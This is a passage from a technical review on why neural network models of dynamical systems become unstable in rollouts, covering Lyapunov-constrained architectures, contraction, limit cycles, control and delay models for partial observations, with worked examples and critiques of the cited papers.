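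For each dimension, Balogh and colleagues trained 100 networks and ran each from 30 starting states for 1,000 time units. They counted a rollout as stable if every variable stayed within a generous margin around its normal range. For comparison, they trained networks on 10,000 states from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of every variable.

| Dimension | Stable rollouts, trained on one orbit | Stable rollouts, trained on spread-out states |
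|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 3% | 100% |
| 7 to 10 | 0% | 100% |

The instability came from the variables with the simplest dynamics in the system, and the chaotic part on its own caused none. The less stable networks, trained on one orbit, had better one-step scores, explaining more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in their test data, compared with about 99.7 per cent for the stable ones. The figures of 60 and 22 per cent are near the 50 and 25 per cent that random linear weights would give for one and two unlearnable directions. This may be a coincidence, since the networks were nonlinear and the experiment did not vary the initial weights separately. The remedy requires the true rate of change at arbitrary states, which Balogh and colleagues note is difficult to sample for climate models.

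Linot and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Their data were a single trajectory, already on the attractor, sampled every 0.25 time units over 100,000 time units. A standard neural ODE followed the true solution about as well as the other models for roughly four Lyapunov times, the limit set by chaos (one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e). Later, short waves that barely exist in the true solution grew in the prediction, and it left the attractor.

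Adding a separate linear term, fitted along with the rest of the network, kept the rollouts on the attractor. They returned to it even when Linot and colleagues added large random errors to the short waves of the starting state. The fitted coefficients were 100 to 150 times smaller than the true equation requires. Apparently the data hardly determined how strongly short waves should decay, though the nonlinear part of the network may have supplied some of the missing damping. A rough value was enough for stability, which bears on how strong such added damping should be, a question Floryan leaves open.

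### Measuring the missing contraction

Dai and colleagues measured how a trained network changes small deviations from the attractor. Their network predicts three-dimensional turbulence on a grid of 128 points per side. They disturbed a true state by one-thousandth of its size and compared one step of the network with one step of the numerical solver that produced the data. The table gives the factor by which each multiplied the disturbance.

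| Disturbance | True flow | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| Along the network's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random small-scale noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |

The network's most unstable directions were nearly perpendicular to the flow's, so the network had not merely exaggerated a real instability. Chaos also amplifies errors too slowly to explain the failure. The network's rollouts lasted a median of 21 steps before their energy left a wide band around its starting value, and in that time chaos would increase a 5 per cent error to only about 14 per cent.

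More recordings of the same kind barely helped. Further training on the existing data extended the median to 38 steps, and adding 984 new frames from the attractor extended it to 47. Dai and colleagues then chose 242 states off the attractor where the network was likely to fail, and had the solver compute four future frames from each. With these 968 frames, the network lasted 721 steps. Adding noise to the inputs while keeping the original futures as targets had reached 29 steps.

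The improved network multiplied disturbances in its worst direction by a factor of only 1.01, but it still had not learned to damp small-scale noise, which the true flow more than halves at each step. Its long-run statistics also remained biased.

### When training creates the instability

A stable start is sufficient in Floryan's linear model, but Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) show in *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* that it is not for reservoir computers. Before training, all eigenvalues of a reservoir's internal matrix R lie well inside the unit circle. In a rollout, the output feeds back into the input, and the matrix becomes R + PQ, where P holds the fixed input weights and Q the trained output weights. With a random P, training can move every eigenvalue. In one 200-unit reservoir trained on the Lorenz system, 23 eigenvalues moved outside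 the circle that had contained them all, though the three-dimensional system should need only three.

The solution is to choose P so that its columns lie in a three-dimensional subspace that R maps into itself. The product PQ can then change the state only within that subspace. In suitable coordinates, the matrix has the same block form as Floryan's, with a lower-right block that training cannot change. Floryan's block could cause instability because it held arbitrary weights, but this one is a safeguard because the designer made it contracting in advance.

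Oishi and colleagues tested whether the reconstructed attractor attracts nearby states by slightly disturbing 500 internal states and running the model from each. With one random input layer, 71 per cent returned to the attractor, and with the new designs all did. Other random layers did better or worse, but none of the newly designed layers fell below 97 per cent. Along the trajectory, deviations away from the attractor shrank by nearly half per step with the new designs, measured over 16 steps, and grew everywhere with the random layer.

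Oishi and colleagues also perturbed the trained weights with a random matrix of size 0.0001. The attractor survived in 93 and 87 per cent of runs for two versions of the new design, and in 26 per cent for random input layers. This agrees with the earlier result that a system with a wide stability margin tolerates larger model errors. The evidence comes from sampled points along the attractor, and they state that it does not prove attraction everywhere around it. Stability did not ensure accuracy. On a benchmark of 134 chaotic systems, using the same settings throughout, one version forecast 44 systems accurately for more than 20 Lyapunov times, but 46 for less than one.

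### Learning contraction from neighbouring states

The attractor is slightly thick in some directions, so these are nearly, but not completely, unlearnable. Recordings then contain pairs of nearby states, and how the gap between them changes gives information about the Jacobian. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) use this information to train neural ODEs. Around each recorded state, they collect neighbours in a shell, excluding those so close that measurement noise would hide their relative motion. The model uses its first and second derivatives to predict how the group spreads or contracts, and the training loss compares the predicted group with the recorded one.

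Ko and colleagues tested the method on chaotic systems with three, four and six dimensions. Each training set had 50 trajectories of 1,000 points, with noise of 1, 5 or 10 per cent, and they ran each experiment with three sets of initial weights. On the Lorenz system with 10 per cent noise, ordinary training learned the rate of change moderately well over most of the attractor, but its Jacobians were completely wrong. Training on neighbours gave the most accurate Jacobians in every setting. A rival method that matches the long-run distribution of states did slightly better on long-run statistics. At low noise, even ordinary training reproduced the attractors, so a good rollout did not always require better Jacobians.

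With more noise, ordinary training reproduced the Lyapunov exponents poorly, especially the negative ones, which describe how fast states return to the attractor. The attractor is thinnest in the corresponding directions. Training on neighbours gave the most accurate exponents, but those neighbours also come from recordings on the attractor. If the attractor has no thickness in some direction, as with the decaying variables that Balogh and colleagues added to the Lorenz system, no neighbour lies in that direction and the method has nothing to compare.

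## The Manek and Kolter experiments and models built to be stable

Added noise, extra simulations and training on neighbouring states are all meant to supply information that stable recordings lack. Manek and Kolter instead restricted the model itself, so that every function it can represent is stable, whatever its weights or training data. They presented the work at NeurIPS in 2019 and posted it as a preprint in January 2020, so later papers cite it under both years. Earlier methods mostly added a penalty to the training loss wherever a candidate Lyapunov function failed to decrease. Such a penalty acts only at the sampled states, so it guarantees little about other states.

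### Correcting the velocity

The model combines two networks. One, written f̂, proposes a velocity at every state, as an ordinary neural ODE does. The other, V, is the Lyapunov function. Its gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and by the chain rule V changes at the rate ∇V·f along a trajectory with velocity f. Manek and Kolter require

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x)

at every state x, where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

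At any one state, the velocities that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, whose flat boundary is at right angles to ∇V. If f̂(x) already lies in the half-space, the model uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the nearest velocity that does. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the corrected velocity is f̂ − s∇V for some number s. Setting ∇V·(f̂ − s∇V) equal to −αV gives s = (∇V·f̂ + αV)/‖∇V‖². One formula covers both cases:

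f = f̂ − ∇V × max(0, ∇V·f̂ + αV)/‖∇V‖²

For example, let V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, and suppose that at the state (1, 0) the first network outputs the velocity (0.5, 1). Then V = 1, ∇V = (2, 0) and ∇V·f̂ = 1, so V would rise at a rate of 1 when it has to fall at a rate of at least 1. The excess is 2. Dividing it by ‖∇V‖² = 4 and multiplying by ∇V gives a correction of (1, 0). Subtracting this from the network's output gives the model's velocity, (−0.5, 1). The correction turns the outward motion inward and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

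Ordinary gradient descent trains both networks at once through this formula. It may not find the best stable model, because the joint problem is not convex. Manek and Kolter point out that this is true even when the dynamics are linear and V is quadratic.

### A Lyapunov function with one minimum

The formula divides by ‖∇V‖², so the gradient must not vanish anywhere except at the equilibrium. Making V positive everywhere else does not guarantee this. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, give the example V = x² + sin²(πx), which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere but has another local minimum near x = 0.90. A state that moves downhill from x = 1 stops there. They also show that a penalty on the rate of change of V can be zero at such a point, so training may leave the false equilibrium in place.

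Manek and Kolter exclude extra minima by making V convex. They use an input-convex network, whose layers have the form

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ)

where all entries of Uᵢ are positive and σ is convex and never decreases. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, adding a linear function of x does not change that, and neither does applying σ. The output g(x) is therefore convex, though its minimum could be anywhere. The Lyapunov function is

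V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²

with a small positive ε. The first term is zero at the origin and never negative, and the second makes V positive everywhere else. For σ they use a smoothed ramp: zero for negative inputs, s²/(2d) for inputs s between 0 and d, and s − d/2 above that. The quadratic piece makes V differentiable everywhere.

The proof of stability takes only a few lines. The first term of V is convex with its lowest value at the origin, so its gradient never has a component pointing back towards the origin. The gradient of V therefore has length at least 2ε‖x‖, and the formula is defined everywhere except at the origin. V also lies between two quadratics,

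ε‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ M‖x‖²

for some constant M. Near the origin, σ squares a quantity that is at most proportional to ‖x‖, and far away g grows no faster than ‖x‖. The required inequality says that V falls at least as fast as a decaying exponential, so V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) e^(−αt). Combining this with the two quadratics gives ε‖x(t)‖² ≤ M‖x(0)‖² e^(−αt), and taking the square root,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2)

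This is global exponential stability. The paper gives the factor in the bound as M/ε, but it should be √(M/ε). The printed bound is still true because M is at least as large as ε, but it is looser. If M/ε is 100, the printed bound allows a state to reach 100 times its starting distance from the equilibrium, while the correct limit is 10 times.

The argument never mentions training. Manek and Kolter drew networks with random weights, applied the correction, and obtained stable dynamics before fitting anything.

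### Pendulums and video textures

The main experiment used damped pendulums made of one to eight rigid links. The state consists of an angle and an angular velocity for each link, so a pendulum with n links has 2n state components. The velocity network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the Lyapunov network had two hidden layers of 60. Manek and Kolter trained the models on states paired with their exact rates of change, which they computed from the equations of motion with a symbolic algebra program. Training therefore used no numerical solver or rollouts.

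Manek and Kolter then compared rollouts of about 1,000 steps for the eight-link pendulum. Both models' errors rose at first, but the constrained model's error later fell while the ordinary network's kept rising. They also averaged the error over 999 steps for chains of different lengths and report a substantial improvement over ordinary networks.

The late fall in error is weak evidence of accuracy. The true pendulum comes to rest hanging down, and the constrained model has to come to rest at the same point, so the distance between them eventually shrinks to zero even if the model is poor. The model dx/dt = −x, not fitted to the data at all, would show the same decline. The error early in the rollout and the average error over all steps are more informative.

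The ordinary network's rising error shows that its predictions did not settle where the pendulum did, at least within the test. From the error alone, we cannot tell whether they blew up, drifted slowly, or entered a false oscillation that never dies out. The experiment also does not isolate the cause. The training states may have hardly covered some directions, the learned derivatives may have been wrong near the equilibrium, or the network may have been too small. Testing the first explanation would require varying the spread of the training states. A fair comparison would also give the ordinary model as many weights as the constrained model, which had a second network.

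Later papers often summarise the lesson as "a model trained on stable data may become unstable". Manek and Kolter make the more cautious claim that very little can be guaranteed about an ordinary network's behaviour. The closest source for the later wording is *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021), in which Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues were describing their own model with delays.

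The second experiment used video textures, short clips of repetitive motion that a program continues indefinitely. One half of an autoencoder compressed each frame into 320 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turned such numbers back into an image. The dynamics model predicted how the numbers change over time. When this model was an ordinary network, the numbers quickly diverged and the decoder produced a static image. The constrained model kept producing varied, realistic frames. The evidence is sample frames and plotted trajectories, without an error measure.

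This experiment fits the theorem less well than the pendulum experiments do, because the training loss uses the model's output as the next compressed state, whereas the theorem defines it as a velocity. In the worked example, the output (−0.5, 1) is safe as a velocity because V falls, but as the next state it raises V from 1 to 1.25. Manek and Kolter describe generating the videos by integrating the model numerically, which again uses the output as a velocity. If the theorem does apply, the compressed state must approach a single point, so the constrained model's video must also eventually become static. A static image alone therefore doesn't prove divergence, and the plotted trajectories are better evidence.

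### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees that the model converges, which is an error if the real system converges more slowly or not at all. Near its lower equilibrium, the pendulum with damping of 0.5 per second decays like e^(−0.25t). The model must decay at a rate of at least α/2, so any α above 0.5 makes it settle faster than the real pendulum. A frictionless spring never settles, so any positive α makes the model settle when it shouldn't.

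The method also requires a single equilibrium at a known position. Each link in an eight-link pendulum can hang down or balance upright, so the pendulum has 2⁸ = 256 equilibria, but the constrained model can have only one. At the others, the true velocity is zero, but the inequality forces the model's state to move at a speed of at least αV/‖∇V‖. For a single pendulum with V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, this speed is π/2 at the upright position. A steeper V would reduce the error. If the angle counts full turns, a pendulum that swings over the top once comes to rest at 2π, but the model returns to 0.

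At the origin, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program that evaluates it there gets no valid number. The corrected velocity can also jump there. For a one-dimensional state with V = x², α = 1 and a proposed velocity of 0.1 everywhere, the corrected velocity is 0.1 just to the left of the origin but −x/2, which is almost zero, just to the right.

In *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022), Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano add the missing condition f̂(0) = 0 and note that the original theorem does not discuss smoothness at the origin. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026), Harting, Johansson and colleagues object that the factor ∇V/‖∇V‖² diverges near the equilibrium, so models with such projections are not locally Lipschitz. This objection seems too pessimistic for the version with f̂(0) = 0. If f̂ is Lipschitz, the numerator shrinks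 like ‖x‖², which offsets the diverging factor and keeps the corrected velocity Lipschitz.

Finally, the theorem holds in continuous time, and a computer takes finite steps. The worked example extends to a whole system. Let the proposed velocity be (0.5x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 0.5x₂), an outward spiral. The correction turns it into (−0.5x₁ − x₂, x₁ − 0.5x₂), an inward spiral that decays like e^(−0.5t). The simplest solver, Euler's method, moves the state in a straight line for a time h, which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

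1 − h + 1.25h²

The distance shrinks at each step only when the step size h is less than 0.8. With h = 1, it grows by 12 per cent per step and reaches about 70,000 times its starting value after 100 steps, even though the model satisfies the theorem exactly.

### Beyond convex functions

Convexity is sufficient to exclude false minima but not necessary, and it limits the motions the model can represent. Under a convex V, the states with V below any given value form a convex region, while the true dynamics may need a curved one. Manek and Kolter therefore offer an option that first passes the state through an invertible function F:

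V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖²

Manek and Kolter argue that an invertible function can bend a convex region but cannot create new minima. This is true of g(F(x)), but the proof has a gap because the function does not bend the term ε‖x‖². Suppose the first term of V is zero throughout a C-shaped region with the equilibrium at one tip, so that V is just ε‖x‖² there. V then has a second local minimum on the opposite arm, close to the arm's nearest point to the equilibrium. Moving along the arm from there increases the distance, and leaving the arm towards the equilibrium soon makes the first term rise. The formula divides by zero again at this minimum.

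Zhong and colleagues avoid the gap by transforming the state with a map Ψ and adding no further term. Their function is V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is smooth, has a smooth inverse and maps the origin to itself. Its gradient is 2JᵀΨ(x), where J is the Jacobian of Ψ. Because J is invertible, the gradient is zero only where Ψ(x) is zero, which is at the equilibrium.

Each layer of the invertible network Ψ leaves some components y₁ of the state unchanged and replaces the others, y₂, with e^(s(y₁)) y₂ + t(y₁). The functions s and t can be arbitrary networks, since subtracting t and dividing by the exponential undoes the layer exactly. Zhong and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a smooth Lyapunov function with a single critical point, and that under a mild condition this function can be written as ‖Ψ(x)‖². They used this form to train controllers with a penalty. Using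 it as V in Manek and Kolter's formula would also rule out minima away from the equilibrium, but exponential stability would still require the two quadratic bounds on V.

*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (Min, Richards and Azizan, 2023) leaves the network inside V unconstrained and replaces the correction's denominator, ‖∇V‖², with 0.001 wherever it is smaller than that. This prevents division by zero but makes the correction too small wherever the replacement applies. The stability guarantee depends on training having removed every false minimum.

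### Cycles and limited basins

Many stable systems never come to rest. A heartbeat or the flow behind a bridge pillar, for example, settles into a repeating motion called a limit cycle, which a model with a globally stable equilibrium cannot reproduce. In *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) replace the equilibrium with an invariant set, which trajectories never leave once inside.

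The shape of the real cycle is usually unknown, so they learn an invertible map φ from the state to new coordinates in which the cycle is a circle. A base network proposes a velocity in these coordinates. A first correction, modelled on Manek and Kolter's, makes a Lyapunov function fall outside the circle. Its value is

V(z) = σ(q(z) − q(Pz)) + ε‖z − Pz‖²

where q is an input-convex network and Pz is the point of the set nearest to z. A second correction removes any velocity across the circle for states on it, so that they stay there.

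This guarantee also has gaps. The derivation assumes that the set is convex, but a circle is not convex, and its centre has no single nearest point on it. The velocity along the circle can also be zero somewhere, in which case the model has an attracting circle but not a cycle. Finally, the printed formula converts the corrected velocity back with the inverse of φ, but for a differential equation the chain rule requires the inverse of φ's Jacobian.

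Takeishi and Kawahara's most demanding test was the flow past a cylinder, which starts near an unstable equilibrium and develops a regular trail of vortices. They compressed 89,351 grid values into 26 components, added noise and trained the models only on the stretch before the cycle had fully formed. They then started the models' predictions close to the cycle. Neither the unconstrained model nor the one with a stable equilibrium reproduced it. The model with a stable circle produced plausible vortices, slightly out of phase with the true ones. Its training data contained no fully formed cycle, but Takeishi and Kawahara had built the assumption that one exists into the model.

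An equilibrium may also attract only some states, and Harting and colleagues show why a global stability guarantee then causes errors. Trajectories that start on the boundary of a basin of attraction stay on it. If V is constant along the boundary, a correct model has ∇V·f = 0 there, but the inequality requires ∇V·f to be at most −αV. The resulting velocity error is about αV/‖∇V‖, which is small only if V is extremely steep.

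Their own model discards the proposed velocity's entire component along ∇V and substitutes a prescribed one, so that

dV/dt = −‖∇V‖ ω (1 − V²)

where a further network gives the positive function ω. V falls where it is below 1 and stays constant where it equals 1. The model's basin is therefore exactly the region V < 1, and two extra loss terms push this region to match the recorded trajectories. A state that the data show entering the region should belong to it, and one that leaves should not.

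On three two-dimensional test systems, the learned region classified between 96.5 and 98.8 per cent of starting states correctly. A standard method that used the true equations scored lower, between 64.8 and 93.3 per cent, because it is designed to include only states that it can certify. The basin is exact only for the model and can differ from the real system's. For one system, 3.3 per cent of the starting states that the model predicted would settle do not.

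### Damping and contraction

Linot and colleagues stabilise a model with less machinery. Their neural ODE has the form

du/dt = Au + F(u)

where A is a learned matrix and F a nonlinear network. In many physical systems a linear term such as viscosity removes energy from short waves. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky experiment described earlier, the fitted damping was far too weak and still kept rollouts on the attractor.

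They found the same with the viscous Burgers equation, which describes waves that steepen into shocks and then decay. On a grid of 512 points, A pulled each point's value towards those of its neighbours at a rate proportional to the difference between them. The learned coefficient was 45, while the correct one is 210. A therefore damped the shortest wave the grid can hold, in which neighbouring points have opposite signs, at a rate of 180 instead of 840. Both rates remove the wave almost at once, which may explain why the wrong coefficient mattered so little. In the ordinary neural ODE, short waves persisted and the error kept growing, while the errors of the damped models levelled off. Random noise in the starting state made the ordinary model much worse but hardly affected the damped ones.

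Linot and colleagues impose no stability constraint, and A could in principle have learned to amplify. But a simple argument shows when such a model cannot blow up. Suppose A is symmetric with all eigenvalues at or below −c, and the output of F is never longer than b. Then the length of the state changes at a rate of at most

b − c‖u‖

which is negative whenever ‖u‖ exceeds b/c. Every rollout ends up within about that distance of the origin. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model appears to meet both conditions. The last hidden layer of F had sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, so F is bounded. The printed coefficients of A give eigenvalues between −7.7 and −0.14, though they are rounded to one decimal, and the upper value could be slightly positive. This bound prevents blow-up without forcing the motion to stop, so unlike a global Lyapunov function it is compatible with chaos. It does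 not ensure that the attractor inside the ball is the right one.

A stronger condition on F makes the same form contracting. Suppose the linear term is −cx and F has a Lipschitz constant L smaller than c. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at a rate of at least (c − L) times itself, so it decays at least as fast as e^(−(c−L)t). The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds L, so a designer can enforce the limit by bounding each layer's constant. For a one-step map, keeping this product below 1 is enough to guarantee contraction.

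Contraction also limits the rollout error, which Manek and Kolter's theorem does not. By the bound given earlier for contracting equations, a rollout that starts from the true state stays within ε/(c − L) of the true trajectory, where ε is now the largest error in the model's velocity at the true states. That error can be tested on new recordings, and the architecture already controls the stretching at unrecorded states.

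Contraction is a severe restriction, however. Besides a second equilibrium, it excludes chaos and also limit cycles, since two points on the same cycle never come together. Even a pendulum's small swings violate it in ordinary Euclidean distance, so the designer has to choose or learn another measure of distance to represent them. A less demanding constraint limits a model's energy output relative to its energy input. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes a method that imposes such a limit by slightly changing the weights of a neural model. It also lists extensions of Manek and Kolter's method to random disturbances and to chaotic systems with an invariant set.

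### From a stable model to a stable machine

A controlled system also has an input u, such as a motor's torque. Many machines are unstable until a controller acts on them, so it would be wrong to apply the original correction for every input. Kashima and colleagues therefore learn a controller together with the dynamics and V, and correct the model only so that it is stable when that controller is running. They tested this on a Van der Pol oscillator, which has an unstable equilibrium and a limit cycle without control. The learned model kept the limit cycle, and the learned controller brought both the model and the true oscillator to rest.

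A stable model does not by itself guarantee that the true system is stable. Kashima and colleagues prove that the true system is stable if the model's velocity error at every state in a region is smaller than W(x) divided by a bound on ‖∇V‖, where W(x) is the rate at which V decreases under the model. In their first run, this condition failed at 13 of 10,000 grid points. After they changed the settings, it held at all 10,000, but the controller's output became much larger. They conclude that the true system is certain to be stable. This slightly overstates the result, because the check does not cover states between the grid points, and because with their choice of W the allowed error shrinks like ‖x‖² near the equilibrium, faster than the error of most learned models.

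Min and colleagues extend the method to systems in which the effect of the input is also unknown. Their theorem makes the data requirement explicit. The true system reaches any chosen distance r from the equilibrium if

(L₁ + L₂)δ + e < αεr²/G

Here L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the model, e is the largest velocity error on the training data, G is the largest gradient of V outside that distance, and δ is the largest gap between a state under control and the nearest training sample. For α = 1, ε = 0.5, G = 2, r = 0.1 and L₁ + L₂ = 2, δ must be below 0.00125 even if the model fits every sample perfectly. Halving r cuts the permitted gap to a quarter. The guarantee for the real machine therefore again depends on data that cover the state space densely, which stable trajectories do not provide.

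*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) continues this line of work by learning the controller with models whose structure makes them stable.

### What stability costs in accuracy

The comparison by Harting and colleagues suggests that the accuracy lost by building in stability depends on how far the true system is from being globally stable. The table gives relative trajectory errors for two systems. The first is a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, whose equilibrium attracts only the states inside a closed curve. The second is a model of two electrical generators, which has the same equation as a damped pendulum under constant torque. The port-Hamiltonian model in the table is an energy-based design that can lose energy but not create it.

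| System and measure | Manek and Kolter | Port-Hamiltonian | Harting and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol, median | 0.653 | 5.712 | 0.078 |
| Reversed Van der Pol, mean | 0.571 | 22.243 | 0.524 |
| Generators, median | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Generators, mean | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.162 |

On the oscillator, the median error was about eight times as high with the global constraint as with the local one. The mean errors were almost equal because the locally stable model fitted some trajectories badly. On the generators, Manek and Kolter's model had the lowest errors. A small change to the true velocities makes that system globally stable, so the global constraint adds little error, and the model does not also have to learn a basin. Harting and colleagues prove that their design can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, within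 its basin, if the component networks are flexible enough. They have not shown that two of the three networks they used are flexible enough, and they suggest that these two may explain the badly fitted trajectories.

Guaranteed stability can also limit robots that learn movements from human demonstrations. In *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration*, Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) trained the stable model to draw handwritten letters. For an "o" or a "d", where the pen starts close to its goal, the model went straight to the goal and skipped most of the letter. This is consistent with the bound derived above, because a trajectory can never move farther from the equilibrium than √(M/ε) times its starting distance. The model also missed loops, but stability only partly explains that. Where a path crosses itself, the pen passes through one position with two different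 velocities, and a model whose only input is position cannot produce both.

Auddy and colleagues solved both problems by adding to the state a clock that rises from 0 to 1 during the movement. With the clock, the stable model's errors were similar to those of an unconstrained neural ODE that also had one. The original proof does not directly apply, because it requires every component of the state to approach zero, but the clock ends at 1. So they also tested convergence experimentally, with new starting positions and longer rollouts. Training took 20 to 25 minutes per movement, compared with 10 for the unconstrained model.

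Their printed correction also differs slightly from the original. It subtracts a term proportional to αV even where the proposed velocity already satisfies the inequality. If their program does the same, it pulls their model towards the goal more strongly than Manek and Kolter's method requires, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

In one setting, the stability constraint improved accuracy. Auddy and colleagues trained a compact network to generate the weights of the dynamics models for 26 movements. The network learned the movements one after another, without access to the earlier demonstrations. It retained all 26 with stable models, but with unconstrained models the errors became large after the ninth. The two kinds of model performed almost equally well when each movement had its own network. The constraint probably helped because small errors in the generated weights can make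 an unconstrained model diverge, while a stable model's trajectories still reach the goal.

Orientations are harder to model because they form a curved space, in which turning far enough leads back to the start. Auddy and colleagues convert them to ordinary vectors before training and convert the predictions back. *Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds* (2025) instead applies the Lyapunov constraint to neural ODEs defined directly on the curved space.

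## Experiments with sparse, noisy and partial observations

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues trained models on incomplete recordings, such as a camera would make if it captured only positions, at intervals and with some error. Some of these models fitted the data well but diverged on new trajectories. Manek and Kolter, by contrast, had given their pendulum models every angle and angular velocity.

### Why a position is not enough

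A spring's position, like the pendulum's angle, does not determine which way it is moving. For a frictionless spring (d²x/dt² = −x), a model whose only input is x must predict the same rate of change at each position whether the spring is moving out or back, so its predictions cannot oscillate. Its best prediction is the average of the two true rates, which is zero.

In *Neural delay differential equations*, Monsel, Semeraro and colleagues (2024) trained models on only one of the two concentrations in the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. An ordinary neural ODE predicted roughly the average trajectory, with a test error of 0.77. Four models with some form of memory had errors between 0.005 and 0.016.

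One fix is to add hidden variables to the state, which gives an augmented neural ODE. The network can use a hidden variable as a velocity, but the recorded data don't include its starting value.

The other repair uses past observations. If v is the spring's velocity, its position τ units of time earlier was

x(t − τ) = x(t) cos τ − v(t) sin τ

and solving for v gives

dx/dt = (x(t) cos τ − x(t − τ))/sin τ

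For τ = 2 this is dx/dt = −0.46 x(t) − 1.10 x(t − 2), a delay differential equation, in which the rate of change depends on the past as well as the present. It holds for every oscillation of the spring. A delay of π would not work because the position half a cycle earlier is always −x(t), which adds no information.

A neural delay differential equation replaces the formula with a network f:

dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − Kτ))

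A model that takes a list of delayed observations as input can represent the system exactly if no two states produce the same list. Takens' theorem guarantees this for typical measurements when the system moves on a smooth set of dimension d and the list has more than 2d entries. The theorem gives little guidance on how long the delays should be. Monsel and colleagues therefore train the delays together with the network's weights, and in their tests learned delays consistently gave lower training errors than fixed ones. *Data-driven Methods for Delay Differential Equations* (2025) also trains the delays and weights together.

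### Guessing the hidden starting values

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tried both repairs on the frictionless spring. They recorded 150 noise-free positions over 30 time units from each of two starting states, one at rest with a displacement of 1 and one at the centre with a speed of 2.

| Model | Training error | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable, true starting value supplied | 0.024 | 300 |
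| Hidden variable, starting value learned | 0.59 | 300 |
| One delay of 2 | 0.0090 | 80 |
| Ten delays, 0.3 apart | 0.0046 | 80 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 1.25, and the model with learned starting values only roughly halved that. Its hidden starting values were set to zero before training, although the spring is moving at full speed at the start of the second recording. Training had to correct the starting values and the dynamics together, and the right value for each depends on the other.

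These are training errors. Forecasting is harder in practice because a learned starting value applies to only one trajectory, so every new forecast needs a new guess at that value.

In a predator-prey test where the models received data only on the prey, the error was 0.31 for the model given the true starting values, 0.88 for the model that learned them, and 0.023 for the model that used delays. Starting values cannot fully explain the delay model's advantage, because it also beat the model given the true ones. All three models trained for 100 minutes, but the delay model completed more than twice as many steps in that time and trained on shorter segments.

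The results of Monsel and colleagues fit the same diagnosis. Their augmented neural ODE had the lowest test error on the Brusselator. Every trajectory began with the unrecorded concentration at zero, which may have removed the need to guess its starting value. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, recorded at five of 128 points, the hidden starting values differed between trajectories, and the augmented model's error was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the delay model.

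The initial state of a model with hidden variables can be estimated from observations instead of guessed. *Recognition Models to Learn Dynamics from Partial Observations with Neural ODEs* (2022) estimates it from a stretch of observations with an observer, a filter driven by the observations. The neural ODE then runs forward from the estimate. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses a contracting neural ODE as the filter. Two copies of a contracting filter that start in different states approach each other when they receive the same observations, so the effect of a wrong initial guess fades.

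This kind of contraction applies while the model keeps receiving true observations. In a rollout the model receives its own predictions instead, so the contraction does not make a forecast stable. Wikner and colleagues warn that reservoir computers, too, may follow the data closely when they receive true observations and still amplify small errors when they run on their own predictions.

### Reconstructing the initial history

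A delay model needs no hidden starting values, but it needs an initial history as long as its longest delay. This history must be a continuous curve, not just a list of K + 1 past observations, because the solver needs x(t − τ) at every instant between −τ and 0 as t runs from 0 to τ.

Joining the observations directly is risky when they are noisy. If a sensor records an angle every 0.02 seconds with a standard error of 0.05 radians, a velocity calculated from two neighbouring readings has a standard error of about 3.5 radians per second, which is more than the top speed of many swings.

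Schlaginhaufen and colleagues smooth the history with Gaussian process regression. This method treats the unknown curve as random and assumes that its values at nearby times are strongly correlated. The smoothed curve is

ψ(t) = k(t, T)(K_TT + σ²I)⁻¹Y

where T lists the observation times, Y the observed values, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The function k gives the assumed correlation between two times, and K_TT contains its values for all pairs of observations. In effect, ψ(t) is a weighted sum of the observations in which nearby ones usually count most. A larger σ² gives a smoother curve. The method estimates the noise and the time scale of the correlation from the data, and the observations need not be evenly spaced.

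### Delays add unlearnable directions

The spring also shows how a delay model can match every recording and still be unstable. With τ = 4, the formula derived above becomes

dx/dt = 0.86 x(t) + 1.32 x(t − 4)

This equation is exact for every real oscillation, but it also has a solution that grows like e^(0.9t). Adding one millionth to the whole initial history produces an error of about 1 after 15 units of time, or less than two and a half cycles. With τ = 2, the extra solutions all decay. Both equations fit clean recordings equally well, because the growing solution starts from histories that a real spring never produces.

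Zhang and colleagues traced the failure of their magnetic pendulum model to the same cause. Their regression receives the present state and the state 0.01 time units earlier. With 1,000 training trajectories, and leaving aside position and magnetic forces, its rule for one component of velocity was approximately

next velocity = −0.10 × present velocity + 1.10 × previous velocity

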